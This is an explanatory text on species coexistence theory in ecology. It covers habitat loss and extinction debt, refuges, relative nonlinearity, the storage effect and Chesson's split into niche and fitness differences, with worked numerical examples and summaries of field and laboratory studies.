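In the patch model, the best competitor is the species most at risk when people destroy habitat. Colonists that land on destroyed patches die, so a species with colonization rate c needs at least a fraction m/c of the patches to remain. The best competitor needs the most because it colonizes most slowly. In the example with c1 = 0.2, c2 = 0.8 and m = 0.1, the stronger species dies out once half of the patches are gone, while the weaker one survives until 87.5% are gone. As habitat loss increases to the point where the stronger species dies out, the weaker one's share of the original patches rises from 25% to 37.5%.

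In *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, Tilman, May and colleagues (1994) found that many species disappear in the same order as destruction increases, from the best competitor to the worst. These extinctions can come long after the destruction. If 55% of the patches disappear in the example, the stronger species eventually shrinks by only 1% per unit of time, so it takes about 70 units to halve, seven times as long as an average patch lasts between disturbances. Tilman, May and colleagues called these future extinctions a debt because a species that is still abundant may already be certain to disappear.

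The prediction depends on the species coexisting because of the trade-off. Pacala and Rees showed that if the species coexist because of a successional niche instead, and seeds reach every site, habitat loss need not cause any extinctions.

### Competitors that escape the trade-off

A species that competes well and also spreads fast breaks the condition for coexistence. The weaker species' colonization rate must exceed c1²/m, so doubling the stronger species' rate from 0.2 to 0.4 quadruples the rate the weaker one needs, from 0.4 to 1.6.

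People can give introduced plants this advantage by sowing them year after year. Catford, Bode and Tilman (2018), in *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, simulated 20 coexisting species and then gave the species ranked tenth a steady outside supply of seed. Abundances shifted slowly at first, and eventually three, five or seven of the ten weaker species died out, depending on the size of the supply. The nine stronger species were unaffected. Introduced plants that leave their natural enemies behind can gain a similar advantage, because plants that die less often occupy more patches. Catford and colleagues add that most introduced species never become dominant, so advantages of this kind seem to be uncommon.

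### Permanent and temporary refuges

A weaker competitor with a refuge does not need to spread so much faster than its rivals. In Levine and Rees's simulations, the annual plants did coexist when the larger-seeded species could not tolerate the harshest ground, and small-seeded species were the most common. On British dunes, small-seeded species live on the thinnest soils.

In the patch model, a small refuge can greatly reduce how fast the weaker species must colonize to persist. If the stronger species would fill 90% of the patches without a refuge (c1 = 1, m = 0.1), the weaker one must colonize ten times as fast. If the stronger species can't live in 5% of the patches, the weaker one needs to be only about 1.7 times as fast, and with 10% it can be slightly slower than its competitor. As the stronger species spreads faster, the required speed rises without limit if there is no refuge, but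 levels off at m divided by the fraction of patches in the refuge if there is one. At that speed the weaker species can persist in the refuge alone, so a permanent refuge can offset a competitive disadvantage of any size.

A refuge's size and the movement of its inhabitants limit how well it protects the weaker species. In the model, if a refuge makes up 10% of the landscape, 90% of its colonists land outside it, and nearly all of those are lost if the stronger species has filled the rest. The weaker species then needs a colonization rate, c2, above 1 to replace its losses. If half of its colonists stayed in the refuge and the rest scattered, a rate of about 0.18 would be enough. The calculation ignores chance, which threatens any species confined to a few patches.

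How long a refuge protects a weaker species depends on whether the stronger species cannot live there or simply hasn't arrived. The invasion test distinguishes these cases. If a few individuals of the stronger species would increase when placed in the refuge, the refuge only delays contact. An island that a competitor has a 1% chance of reaching each year stays free of it for a century on average, but has less than a 1% chance of staying free for 500 years. Distance gives lasting protection only if new places keep opening as fast as the competitor finds the old ones.

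*Rapid Diversity Loss of Competing Animal Species in Well-Connected Landscapes* simulated a community of similar woodland birds that were all equally good at colonizing. Under all but one of the competitive settings, species disappeared one after another until only one was left.

A species can also lose a permanent refuge if its competitor changes. Catford and colleagues cite the shrub *Clidemia hirta*, which grows twice as fast, dies less often and tolerates shade better when free of its insect and fungal enemies. Without them, it might invade deep shade that once kept it out.

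### Being rare in the right places

Many landscapes have no sharp boundary between refuges and areas where species compete. A weaker species may do better in some places than in others, and its overall growth is higher if its members are concentrated in those better places. Ecologists call this effect fitness-density covariance, though they have seldom measured it in the field. A species' overall growth is its average growth across all places plus the covariance between its local growth and its local density (relative to its average density).

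Suppose a rare species multiplies by 1.4 a year in one half of a landscape and by 0.4 in the other. If it is spread evenly, it multiplies by 0.9 overall and dies out. With 80% of its members in the better half, it multiplies by 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.2, so the covariance adds 0.3. Dispersal must be limited, because offspring that scatter evenly each year undo this concentration. The population stays steady if about 30% of offspring remain in the half where they were born and the rest scatter evenly.

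To promote coexistence, the species' distributions must benefit the rare species more than the common one. They often can, because a common species crowds the places where it grows best and lowers its own growth there, while a rare species has too few individuals to do so. But when dispersal is limited, the covariance between growth and density can put a rare species at a disadvantage, as when young trees grow up among their parents' natural enemies.

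*Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory* groups the competition–colonization trade-off under the same heading, along with coexistence through resources supplied in different proportions in different places. The fugitive species has no preferred habitat, but at any moment it lives in patches the stronger species has not yet reached, which is where it does best.

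## Fluctuating resources and differently curved growth responses, from 1976

A weaker competitor can also benefit from fluctuations over time. In the nest-site model, storms could not save the weaker species because they affected both species' growth equally. The outcome can differ if one species' growth levels off when resources are plentiful while the other's keeps rising. Resource fluctuations then harm the first species more, and in some conditions both can persist on a single resource.

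### Averages on a curve and on a straight line

A predator that needs an hour to catch and eat each animal cannot eat more than 24 a day, however many are available. Its growth rate rises steeply with food when food is scarce and levels off, or saturates, when food is plentiful. A predator that handles its prey very quickly keeps benefiting from extra food.

Let R be the amount of food, and suppose that two species have these growth rates per individual:

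Species A: 2R/(1 + R) − 0.8

Species B: R − 0.7

A breaks even at a food level of R ≈ 0.67 and B at R = 0.7, so A excludes B if food is constant. An established B holds food at 0.7, where A, when rare, grows at a rate of about 0.02. An established A holds food at about 0.67, where B, when rare, shrinks at a rate of about 0.03.

Now suppose food alternates between 0.2 and 1.2, with equal time at each level, so the average is still 0.7. B shrinks at 0.5 in lean periods and grows at 0.5 in rich ones, so its average growth is still zero. A shrinks at 0.47 in lean periods but grows at only 0.29 in rich ones, so its average growth is about −0.09.

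By Jensen's inequality, a species whose growth curve flattens as the resource increases grows more slowly on average when the resource fluctuates than when it stays at its mean. If the curve steepens, the species grows faster on average, and if it is straight, fluctuations make no difference. Ecologists call the resulting mechanism relative nonlinearity because the outcome depends on how much more one species' curve bends than the other's.

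### Two predators on one prey

Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Two Competitors on One Resource*, announced a proof that two predators can coexist indefinitely on a single prey species, even in a uniform and unchanging environment. They credited a 1974 computer simulation by Koch with showing the result first. Their fuller account, *Competitive Exclusion* (1980), gives an example in which the prey would reach a density of 300 without predators. Predator 1 has a growth response that saturates and needs a prey density of 100 to hold steady, while predator 2 has one that does not saturate and needs about 110.

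With only predator 2 present, prey numbers settle at about 110. That is more than predator 1 needs, so predator 1 can invade. With only predator 1 present, prey numbers never settle. When prey are abundant, each predator eats almost as fast as it can, so the prey multiply faster than the predators can remove them. The predators then increase, eat the prey down to low numbers and starve, and the cycle starts again.

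Armstrong and McGehee showed that the average prey density over such a cycle must be above 100. Their argument starts with a straight line that touches predator 1's growth curve at 100, where growth is zero. The curve lies below the line everywhere else because it flattens. Predator 1 returns to its starting abundance over a full cycle, so its average growth is zero. The average height of the line must therefore be above zero. The line rises through zero at 100, so the average prey density must be above 100.

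Predator 2 can invade if this average exceeds the 110 it needs. The average did exceed 110 in the simulation, and a very small number of predator 2 multiplied readily. In general, for the weaker competitor to invade, its requirement must lie between the stronger competitor's requirement and the average density that the stronger competitor's cycles produce.

Armstrong and McGehee concluded that the competitive exclusion principle holds in general only for species that coexist at constant abundances. They also proved that a single resource such as nest sites, which become available again as soon as their occupants die, always settles at a constant level. One species then excludes the others, whatever the shapes of their growth curves.

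### Each species must help its competitor

For species with differently curved responses to coexist, each must also change the resource's fluctuations in a way that favours its competitor, as Hartig, Münkemüller and colleagues (2014) explain in *On the Sympatric Evolution and Evolutionary Stability of Coexistence by Relative Nonlinearity*.

Species A and B from the first example show why. In the table, food is either constant or swings 0.5 above and below its average. An established species neither grows nor shrinks in the long run, which fixes the average amount of food. B holds the average at 0.7 in either case, while A holds it at 0.67 when food is constant and about 0.81 when food swings.

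| Food when A is common | Food when B is common | Growth of A when rare | Growth of B when rare | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 0.02 | −0.03 | A excludes B |
| Swinging | Swinging | −0.09 | 0.11 | B excludes A |
| Swinging | Constant | 0.02 | 0.11 | Both persist |
| Constant | Swinging | −0.09 | −0.03 | First arrival wins |

If food fluctuates by the same amount whichever species is common, the size of the fluctuation determines which species wins. A excludes B when the fluctuation is smaller than about 0.24, and B excludes A when it is larger. Both persist only if food fluctuates more when A is common than when B is.

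Ecologists call a species like A, which copes best with scarcity, a gleaner, and a species like B, which benefits most from a surplus, an opportunist. According to *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, whether the two can coexist depends on what causes the fluctuation. A gleaner can cause population cycles itself, as predator 1 does. If outside factors make the food supply vary, food again fluctuates more when the gleaner is common, because gleaners increase less in response to a surplus and so take longer to use it up. Coexistence is possible in both cases.

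If weather instead changes the birth and death rates of the food species, the effect reverses. Abundant populations usually fluctuate more than scarce ones, and an established opportunist leaves more food uneaten than an established gleaner does. Food therefore fluctuates most when the opportunist is common, which harms the gleaner when it is rare.

Coexistence also depends on how fast resources fluctuate. In the model from *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models* (2022), an external cycle switches food between abundant and scarce. Rapid switching favours the opportunist, while the gleaner can have the advantage in both states if each lasts long enough. The two species coexist only over a limited range of cycle lengths in between.

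### How much more food the weaker species can need

Abrams and Holt (2002), in *The Impact of Consumer–Resource Cycles on the Coexistence of Competing Consumers*, measured how large a disadvantage these cycles can offset in Armstrong and McGehee's model. That limit depends mainly on how strongly the better competitor's feeding saturates, which they expressed as the prey's density without predators divided by the prey density at which the better competitor eats at half its maximum rate. This ratio is 6 in Armstrong and McGehee's example.

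The table converts some of their results into food requirements, expressed as percentages of the prey's density without predators. In every row, the better competitor's death rate is half the death rate at which its cycles would stop.

| Saturation of the better competitor | Food density it needs | Highest density the weaker competitor can need | Largest disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 1.1 times as much food |
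| 2.5 | 11% | 19% | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 10% | 30% | 3 times |
| 10 | 7% | 39% | 5.6 times |

When saturation is strongest, cycles can protect the weaker species as much as a marked difference in diet would. For one such case, Abrams and Holt calculated that two species without cycles could coexist over an equally wide range of requirements only if they had different favourite foods and each ate its favourite about seven times as fast as the other food.

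The table assumes, however, that the weaker species does not saturate at all. Armstrong and McGehee gave predator 2 a straight-line response only to make the explanation easier, and thought saturating responses much more realistic. Abrams and Holt tested the case where both species saturate, in a version of the model with a small, steady inflow of prey. The better competitor had a saturation of 10. When the weaker species did not saturate, the range of food requirements open to it was about 26% of the prey's density without predators. The range fell to 11% when the weaker species had a saturation of 1, 5% at 2 and only 3% at 3, even though the two species still responded very differently to food.

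Strong saturation also produces violent cycles, in which prey can fall many orders of magnitude below their usual density. Real populations would probably not survive such lows. A refuge or an inflow of prey can prevent these lows, but it also shrinks the cycles, which reduces the protection the cycles give.

Abrams and Holt nevertheless thought that ecologists had dismissed the mechanism too quickly. They cited an analysis of 694 long-term records of animal populations in the northern hemisphere, about 30% of which showed cycles. But they knew of no real species that anyone had shown to coexist this way. They also doubted that differences in curvature alone could maintain more than three species on one resource, although in theory there is no limit. The best competitor causes the cycles, so every additional species has to persist under fluctuations it barely affects.

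### Comparison with the storage effect

Most research on fluctuating environments has concentrated on the storage effect, in which different years favour different species and each keeps its gains through bad years. Yuan and Chesson (2009), in *Coexistence by recruitment variation*, compared the storage effect with relative nonlinearity for species that breed repeatedly, when the number of young that establish themselves varies from year to year. The storage effect was much stronger in most cases, but in a narrow range of circumstances only relative nonlinearity stabilized coexistence.

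Yuan and Chesson (2015), in *The relative importance of relative nonlinearity and the storage effect*, were more favourable to relative nonlinearity. They used the lottery model, in which adults keep their sites until they die and the young of all species compete for the vacated sites. Relative nonlinearity contributed substantially to coexistence if the species had very different adult death rates and if the establishment of young was more sensitive to the environment in the species with higher adult death rates.

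These conditions create the necessary feedback. When the short-lived species is common, its uneven success makes competition for sites fluctuate more. Long-lived species benefit more from these fluctuations because they lose few adults in years when competition is severe and can fill many sites when it is mild. Yuan and Chesson also found that relative nonlinearity can compensate for a weak storage effect when the species respond similarly to the environment.

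### Yeasts, algae and grassland plants

Jim Grover's experiments in the 1990s with algae in laboratory cultures showed that a fluctuating nutrient supply sometimes allows species to coexist. Letten, Dhami and colleagues (2018), in *Species coexistence through simultaneous fluctuation-dependent mechanisms*, measured both mechanisms in four species of yeast that live in flower nectar. They grew each species alone at three sugar concentrations and at many concentrations of amino acids, its source of nitrogen, and used the growth curves to simulate competition between all six pairs. Every 48 hours, the simulations moved a fifth of the yeasts to fresh nectar containing a new pulse of amino acids, as pollinators move yeasts between flowers.

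No pair coexisted in the simulations if the sugar concentration stayed constant. When it alternated between 10% and 50%, two pairs did. One consisted of *Metschnikowia reukaufii* and *Metschnikowia koreensis*, and its outcome depended on which mechanisms were at work:

| Mechanisms at work | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | *M. reukaufii* excludes *M. koreensis* |
| Storage effect alone | *M. reukaufii* excludes *M. koreensis* |
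| Relative nonlinearity alone | *M. koreensis* excludes *M. reukaufii* |
| Both | Both persist |

*M. koreensis* had the straighter growth curve, so it gained from the fluctuation in amino acids, while *M. reukaufii* lost. Relative nonlinearity alone would have changed which species won, and *M. reukaufii* then needed the storage effect to recover from rarity. When Letten and colleagues weighted the species' growth rates differently, *M. reukaufii* no longer needed the storage effect.

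Letten and colleagues then grew the yeasts together for 24 days. The results matched 83% of the predictions. *M. reukaufii* and *M. koreensis* coexisted under alternating sugar in three of four cultures, and in four of eight when the experiment was repeated. In the other pair that the simulations had predicted would coexist, one species excluded the other.

In all six pairs, relative nonlinearity narrowed the gap between the stronger and weaker competitors. This fits Chesson's view in 2000 that the mechanism works mostly by making a superior competitor less dominant and rarely maintains coexistence by itself.

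Hallett, Shoemaker and colleagues (2019), in *Rainfall variability maintains grass-forb species coexistence*, changed the timing of rain and the densities of two plants in a Californian grassland, the wild oat *Avena barbata* and the broad-leaved herb *Erodium botrys*. They combined the results in a model of population growth. Variable rainfall raised the growth rates of both species, and the herb could not persist without droughts early in the season.

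In *Rainfall variability promotes coexistence mainly through fluctuating competition*, Lin and Chu (2026) describe a greenhouse experiment in southern China with eight annual plants that often grow together in old fields. They attribute the benefit of variable rainfall mainly to relative nonlinearity in how strongly the plants compete. Plants cannot control how much rain falls, so any feedback that coexistence requires must come from how much competition changes between wet and dry years when each species is common.

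## The storage effect, from 1981

The storage effect, unlike relative nonlinearity, requires species to prefer different conditions, as when a cool year favours one grass and a warm year another. Chesson and Robert Warner introduced it in 1981 with a model inspired by coral reef fish.

### A lottery for vacant sites

In their lottery model, adults, here reef fish, keep their sites until they die. Young fish always outnumber vacant sites, and each site goes to one of them at random, so a species fills vacancies in proportion to the number of young it produces.

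Let d be the fraction of adults that die each year, β1 and β2 the birth rates of the two species in that year, and p the share of sites that species 1 holds. In one year, the number of adults of species 1 multiplies by

1 − d + d β1 / (p β1 + (1 − p) β2)

The term 1 − d is the surviving adults, and the rest is the sites their young win. If species 1 is rare, p is close to 0 and this growth factor becomes 1 − d + d (β1/β2). If birth rates never change, the species with the higher rate takes over the reef.

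Suppose that d = 0.2 and that species 1's birth rate is four times its rival's in one year and a quarter of its rival's in the next. Neither species has an average advantage, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. When species 1 is rare, its growth factor is 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 in the good year and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 in the bad one. Over the two years it grows by a factor of 1.36, which is about 17% a year. Species 2 does equally well when it is rare, because its good years are species 1's bad years. Both therefore recover from rarity, and each ends up with between 47% and 53% of the sites.

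If every adult dies each year (d = 1), the growth factors are 4 and 0.25. The rare species loses in the bad year exactly what it gained in the good one, so rarity gives it no advantage.

### What the mechanism requires

The University of Arizona's *The Storage Effect* lists three ingredients, and the reef example has all of them.

The species must respond differently to the environment. If both fish had their best years together, the ratio of their birth rates would stay the same however much the rates changed. A species with 90% of its rival's birth rate would then shrink by 2% every year, good or bad.

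A common species must also face its strongest competition in its good years. If one fish species holds the whole reef, it may produce four times as many young as usual in a good year, but they still compete for the same 20% of sites, so its numbers do not grow. A rare species has its good year when the common one is breeding poorly, so its young face little competition. Ecologists call this link between good conditions and crowding the covariance between environment and competition. It is strong for a common species and weak or negative for a rare one.

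Finally, something must limit losses in bad years, a condition ecologists call buffered population growth. In the example, a species loses only 20% of its adults even in a year when none of its young survive, while a good year can bring a much larger gain. Long-lived adults provide the buffer in fish and trees, as do dormant seeds or eggs in many short-lived species.

The name "storage" can mislead. According to *Resolving conceptual issues in Modern Coexistence Theory*, the effect has little to do with a robust life stage or with bet-hedging, in which organisms spread their risks over several years. *The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure* (2022) makes the same point in its title. The effect depends on competition harming a species less in its bad years than in its good ones. A long-lived stage often produces this difference, because waiting adults or seeds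 lose little to competition, but it does not help a rare species whose good and bad years match its rival's.

If competition instead does more harm in bad years, the effect reverses, and variation makes it harder for a rare species to recover. This is because the rare species' bad years tend to be its rival's good years, when competition from the rival is strongest.

### How large a disadvantage good years can offset

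Suppose the rival in the reef example produces k times as many young in every year as before. The rare species' birth rate is now 4/k times its rival's in good years and 1/(4k) times in bad ones. It increases only if

(0.8 + 0.8/k)(0.8 + 0.05/k) > 1

which requires k to be below about 1.95. At k = 1.5 the rare species grows by about 5% a year. At k = 2 it shrinks by 0.5% a year and takes about 140 years to halve, and at k = 3 it shrinks by about 7% a year.

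The limit depends on how much conditions change and on how long adults live. In the table, good and bad years alternate.

| Birth rate relative to an equal rival, in good and bad years | Limit if 10% of adults die each year | If 20% die | If 50% die | If all die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice and half | 1.23-fold | 1.20-fold | 1.13-fold | none |
| 4 times and a quarter | 2.04-fold | 1.95-fold | 1.62-fold | none |
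| 10 times and a tenth | 4.8-fold | 4.5-fold | 3.5-fold | none |

Longer lives help because the results of good and bad years add up for adults that breed in many years, but multiply for a species that replaces itself completely each year. With fourfold swings, the limit cannot exceed the average of 4 and 0.25, or about 2.1-fold, however long the adults live. Only larger swings can raise it further.

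These limits apply to a rival that is better in every year by the same factor. A weaker species can survive much larger disadvantages if they fall only in its bad years. Chesson showed in *The stabilizing effect of a random environment* that a species can persist if its favourable periods are good enough, however strongly the environment favours the other species. With d = 0.2, a rare species that has 2.5 times its rival's birth rate every second year persists even if it produces no young in the other years. Its growth factors are then 1.3 and 0.8, so it gains 4% every two years. At 2.25 times its rival's birth rate, it would only break even.

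The rarer good years are, the better they must be. If one year in ten is good and the species produces no young in the other nine, it needs about 33 times its rival's birth rate in the good year to persist. If only 2% of adults die each year, 11 times is enough.

The storage effect cannot save a species whose rival breeds faster every year, because the species' growth factor when rare is then always below 1. With fourfold swings this happens once k exceeds 4, and greater longevity only slows the decline.

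### Water fleas in Oneida Lake

Ecologists first tested the mechanism's components separately, for example by showing that desert plant species differ in the years they germinate. Cáceres (1997), in *Temporal variation, dormancy, and coexistence*, made the first explicit calculation of how much the storage effect contributes in wild populations. She used 30 years of records from Oneida Lake in New York, where two species of the water flea *Daphnia* compete. One species tended to be scarce in the water when the other was abundant.

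Both species lay eggs that can lie dormant in the sediment for many years, as seeds do in soil. The years in which one species did well were largely unrelated to the years in which the other did. Cáceres concluded that *Daphnia galeata mendotae* could not persist in the lake without the storage effect, while *Daphnia pulicaria* could. She could not measure some of the quantities in her calculation, such as how many dormant eggs predators eat, but the result held for a wide range of estimates.

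In a laboratory experiment reported in *The effect of environmental variation on stable coexistence of competitors*, *Daphnia pulex* greatly outnumbered *Daphnia magna* at a constant temperature, and in population simulations *D. magna* had a significant chance of dying out. When the temperature fluctuated, *D. pulex* was much less dominant and the simulated risk to *D. magna* became negligible. This also shows that fluctuation can help a weaker species, though mechanisms other than the storage effect could produce such a result.

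### Prairie grasses in Kansas

Beginning in the 1930s, ecologists at Hays, Kansas, mapped every plant in one-metre squares of fenced prairie each year for more than three decades. Those years included the wettest on record there (1,122 mm of rain) and the driest (226 mm). Adler, HilleRisLambers and colleagues used these maps in *Climate variability has a stabilizing effect on the coexistence of prairie grasses* (2006) to test every requirement of the storage effect on three grasses that made up more than 95% of the plant cover.

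They divided the maps into cells 2 cm wide. For each year they estimated how likely each species was to keep a cell or colonize a new one, given its neighbours within 10 cm. This let them calculate how well a species would do when rare, even in years when it was common overall, because it was always rare in some places.

The grasses lived long enough to buffer their populations against bad years. Between 27% and 40% of individuals, depending on the species, lived three years or more, and the oldest of each species reached 20, 21 and 34 years. The species' good years overlapped only partly, with correlations of 0.17, 0.17 and 0.44 between the yearly growth rates of the three pairs. Warm years, for instance, favoured *Bouteloua curtipendula* and harmed the other two. Crowding reduced growth most in good years, while in bad years neighbours had little effect or even helped.

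Adler and colleagues then simulated each species growing from rarity among the other two. They compared a climate that varied as it had in the records with a constant, average one. *B. curtipendula* grew twice as fast in the variable climate. The other two species, *Bouteloua hirsuta* and *Schizachyrium scoparium*, declined in the constant climate and increased in the variable one. By this estimate, two of the three dominant grasses would eventually disappear if every year were average.

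The evidence comes from a statistical model because researchers cannot hold the Kansas climate constant. Adler and colleagues could not separate real differences between years from measurement error, so some of the variation they simulated may be noise. They also noted that relative nonlinearity might account for part of the benefit.

### Annual plants in the Sonoran Desert

Winter annuals in the Sonoran Desert live a few weeks or months, but their seeds survive in the soil for years. *Functional tradeoffs determine species coexistence via the storage effect* (Angert, Huxman and colleagues, 2009) is based on records from 72 permanent plots near Tucson, Arizona. From 1982 to 2007, researchers visited the plots after each rainfall and recorded which seedlings appeared, survived and produced seed.

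Angert and colleagues calculated that the storage effect raised the growth rate of a rare species by an average of 0.103 a year. Differences in when species germinated contributed 0.052, differences in how well the seedlings then reproduced contributed 0.025, and the covariance between the two contributed 0.027. With no other advantage or disadvantage, a rare species would double its population in about seven years.

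An effect of this size could offset a disadvantage that would otherwise shrink a rare species' population by about 10% a year. But the figure is an average across species, so a particularly weak species may receive less than it needs.

The species' different responses came from a trade-off in how plants use water. Some grow fast by spreading large leaf areas after heavy but infrequent rains. Others grow slowly but use water efficiently, and their leaves work well in the cool periods after light rains. Across nine species, the more two species differed in their leaves and growth habits, the more they differed in which years they reproduced well. Differences in their responses to rainfall matched this pattern, but differences in their responses to temperature or season length did not.

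Long-lived trees are harder to follow through whole generations, but their ages record good and bad years. Colleen Kelly and Michael Bowler estimated the ages of trees from 12 species, in six closely related pairs, in a dry tropical forest in Mexico. In every pair, the locally rarer species had the more irregular distribution of ages. The theory predicts this because a rare species can take full advantage of its good years, while a common one crowds itself. The evidence is indirect, since Kelly and Bowler inferred past reproduction from the trees' present ages.

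### Why the effect is often weak

The result from Kansas does not hold in all dry places with variable rainfall. Adler (2009), in *Weak effect of climate variability on coexistence in a sagebrush steppe community*, analysed long-lived grasses and shrubs and found that climate variability had no consistent stabilizing effect. Different responses to climate were not sufficient, because each species' performance also had to vary enough from year to year. Adler suggested that this variation depends on both the climate and the plants' way of life. Longevity therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, since a plant little affected by drought may also gain little from a wet year.

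*The storage effect is not about bet-hedging or population stage-structure* notes that measurements in real communities have found both stabilizing and destabilizing storage effects. Most studies that measured several mechanisms at once have found the storage effect weaker than others.

Simon Stump and David Vasseur argued in 2023 that the standard models make the storage effect look stronger than it is. These models usually combine large differences between years with species that have nearly equal average performance, but quite small differences in average performance can outweigh a fairly strong storage effect. The reef example is consistent with this, since twofold swings protect the weaker fish against a disadvantage of only about 20%.

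Stump and Vasseur also questioned the assumption that a good year immediately increases competition. If the young produced in a good year start to compete with adults only several years later, the extra competition may arrive in a bad year. The common species then avoids the competition that is supposed to limit its growth in good years.

Generalist enemies can weaken the effect too. Jessica Kuang and Chesson showed in 2009 that predators eating the seeds of all species reduce crowding, so a common species loses less of its advantage in good years. But predators that concentrate on whichever prey is abundant can hold a common species back in its best years, much as competition does.

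### Good places instead of good years

The storage effect also works across space. Different places can favour different species, and a species spreads its risk by scattering offspring among them. No long-lived stage is necessary, because a bad place harms only the individuals that land there.

Suppose half of the reef always favours species 1 fourfold and the other half always favours species 2 fourfold, while the young of both scatter evenly. When rare, species 1 wins on average (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125 sites for every site it would win as an equal competitor. It therefore persists against a rival up to about 2.1 times as good overall. This holds even if all adults die each year, whereas alternating good and bad years would then give no protection. The difference arises because a population's gains and losses add up across space but multiply across generations.

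Unlike fitness-density covariance, the storage effect does not depend on a rare species clustering in good places. In nature the two effects often occur together, because offspring that stay near their parents build up where conditions are good.

Anna Sears and Chesson tested the spatial version in 2007 with two annual plants in the desert near Portal, Arizona, by removing neighbours and counting each plant's flower heads. The introduced *Erodium cicutarium* outcompeted the native *Phacelia popeii* in many situations and would probably have excluded it without the storage effect. But some of the best places for the native were poor for *Erodium*, which may have made up for the native's losses elsewhere. Flower heads are only a stand-in for population growth, so the experiment could not establish whether the native would recover from rarity.

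### When variability causes extinction

The calculations so far assume populations large enough that chance does not matter. In small populations, variability also increases the risk that a run of bad years ends in extinction. Adler and Drake (2008), in *Environmental Variation, Stochastic Extinction, and Competitive Coexistence*, simulated both effects of variability in two annual plants with dormant seeds. The plants' seed production differed by 2% to about 10%, and their germination varied from year to year.

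The two species usually coexisted longest when variation was moderate. A little variation quickly strengthened the storage effect, while the risk of extinction rose fastest at higher levels of variation. The larger the difference in seed production, the more variation the weaker plant needed. If both plants responded identically to the environment, variation slightly shortened the time they coexisted.

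When the plants were nearly equal and variation was greatest, the stronger species died out first in up to 44% of the runs.

The length of good and bad spells also matters. *Antagonistic effects of long- and short-term environmental variation*, a modelling study, found that short-term variation favours coexistence while long-term variation promotes exclusion. The reef fish illustrate one reason. A rare species that loses 15% of its population in a bad year recovers easily if the next year is good. Ten bad years in a row would reduce its population by four fifths, and fifty would reduce a population of 1,000 to less than one fish, so the species could die out before an equal number of good years arrived.

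## Chesson's split into niche differences and fitness differences, 1990 to 2000

Ecologists had separate models for enemies, refuges, fluctuating food and good years, each with its own calculation of how weak a competitor could be and still survive. Chesson put them on a common scale, starting with competition for food under constant conditions in *MacArthur's consumer-resource model* (1990). He turned to conditions that change over time in *Multispecies Competition in Variable Environments* (1994) and added differences between places in 2000. That year he also published *Mechanisms of Maintenance of Species Diversity*, the review that made his niche differences and fitness differences widely known.

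In a 2016 interview with Hari Sridhar, Chesson explained that he wrote the review because ecologists kept confusing how well adapted a species is to a place on average with how it uses that place. The difference had always seemed obvious to him, and he took years to realise that it was not obvious to everyone. The journal accepted his proposal only at the third attempt.

### Two numbers from four coefficients

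In the Lotka–Volterra model, species 1 recovers from rarity if α12/α22 is below 1, and species 2 recovers if α21/α11 is below 1. Each ratio compares the harm that a resident does to the invader with the harm that it does to its own species. Chesson's framework replaces these two ratios with two other numbers:

ρ = √(α12 α21 / (α11 α22))

κ1/κ2 = √(α21 α22 / (α11 α12))

The first, niche overlap, is the square root of the two ratios multiplied together. It is low when the species mostly limit themselves. The second, the fitness ratio, is the square root of the second ratio divided by the first. It is above 1 when species 1 harms species 2 more than species 2 harms species 1, with each measured against the harm that the species do to themselves. The original ratios follow from the new numbers:

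α12/α22 = ρ κ2/κ1

α21/α11 = ρ κ1/κ2

Both species recover from rarity if both right-hand sides are below 1. The first condition gives κ1/κ2 > ρ and the second gives κ1/κ2 < 1/ρ, so coexistence requires

ρ < κ1/κ2 < 1/ρ

Barabás and colleagues point out that ecologists had long known this relation and cite a 1975 paper by John Vandermeer. They write the model with the growth rates inside the brackets, which adds a factor of r1/r2 to the formula for the fitness ratio. The ratio's value is the same, so faster breeding still does not change the outcome.

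In the opening example, where α11 = α22 = 1, α12 = 0.9 and α21 = 0.4, the overlap is √0.36 = 0.6 and the fitness ratio is √(0.4/0.9), or about 0.67. The ratio lies between 0.6 and 1.67, so both species persist. Species 1 has a 1.5-fold fitness disadvantage and could survive a disadvantage of up to 1.67-fold. If α12 is 1.2 and α21 is 0.3, the overlap is again 0.6 but the fitness ratio falls to 0.5, and species 1 disappears.

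Overlap can also exceed 1 in the Lotka–Volterra model, when species harm each other more than they harm themselves. With α12 = 1.1 and α21 = 1.2, ρ is 1.15 and no fitness ratio can satisfy the inequality. The fitness ratio is 1.04, close enough to 1 that neither species can invade the other, so the species that arrives first excludes the other.

### What overlap and fitness consist of

Chesson's 1990 paper reworked a model by the American ecologist Robert MacArthur, in which consumers eat several resources that regrow. Ecologists can use the model to calculate both the niche difference and the fitness difference from what the species eat.

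Suppose two bird species eat small and large seeds, and the two kinds of seed are equally plentiful, nourishing and quick to regrow. Species 1 takes small seeds at a rate of 3 and large seeds at a rate of 1, and species 2 has the opposite rates. With no birds present, each kind of seed has an abundance of 1, so a bird of either species arriving there would take in 4 units of food. Species 1 needs 2 units to maintain its numbers, and species 2 needs only 1.

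Multiplying the two birds' rates for each food and adding the products gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 6. The same sum for each bird paired with itself is 3² + 1² = 10, so the geometric mean for the two birds is also 10. The overlap is the first sum divided by this mean, or 6/10 = 0.6.

Chesson calculates a species' fitness by taking the most food it could harvest, subtracting what it needs to maintain itself, and dividing by how sensitive its growth is to changes in the food supply. The sensitivity is √10 for both birds, so their fitnesses are 2/√10 and 3/√10, a ratio of 0.67. These birds therefore compete exactly as the two species in the opening example do.

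Species 1 survives because species 2 leaves enough seeds for it. When species 2 is alone, it leaves 70% of the small seeds and 10% of the large ones. A few birds of species 1 would then take in 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.2 units each. They need 2, so they would increase. If they needed 2.5, the fitness ratio would be 0.5 and they would die out.

If species 1 ate both foods twice as fast, its surplus over its needs would triple from 2 to 6 units. Its fitness would rise by only half, because its growth would also become twice as sensitive to food. This increase in fitness would be enough to match species 2, and the overlap would stay at 0.6.

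Both numbers depend on the environment as well as the species. If large seeds became half as plentiful, the overlap would rise only to 0.62, but species 2's advantage would shrink from 1.5-fold to about 1.3-fold. If large seeds disappeared, both birds would live on small seeds alone, and their overlap would be 1 even though neither had changed its habits.

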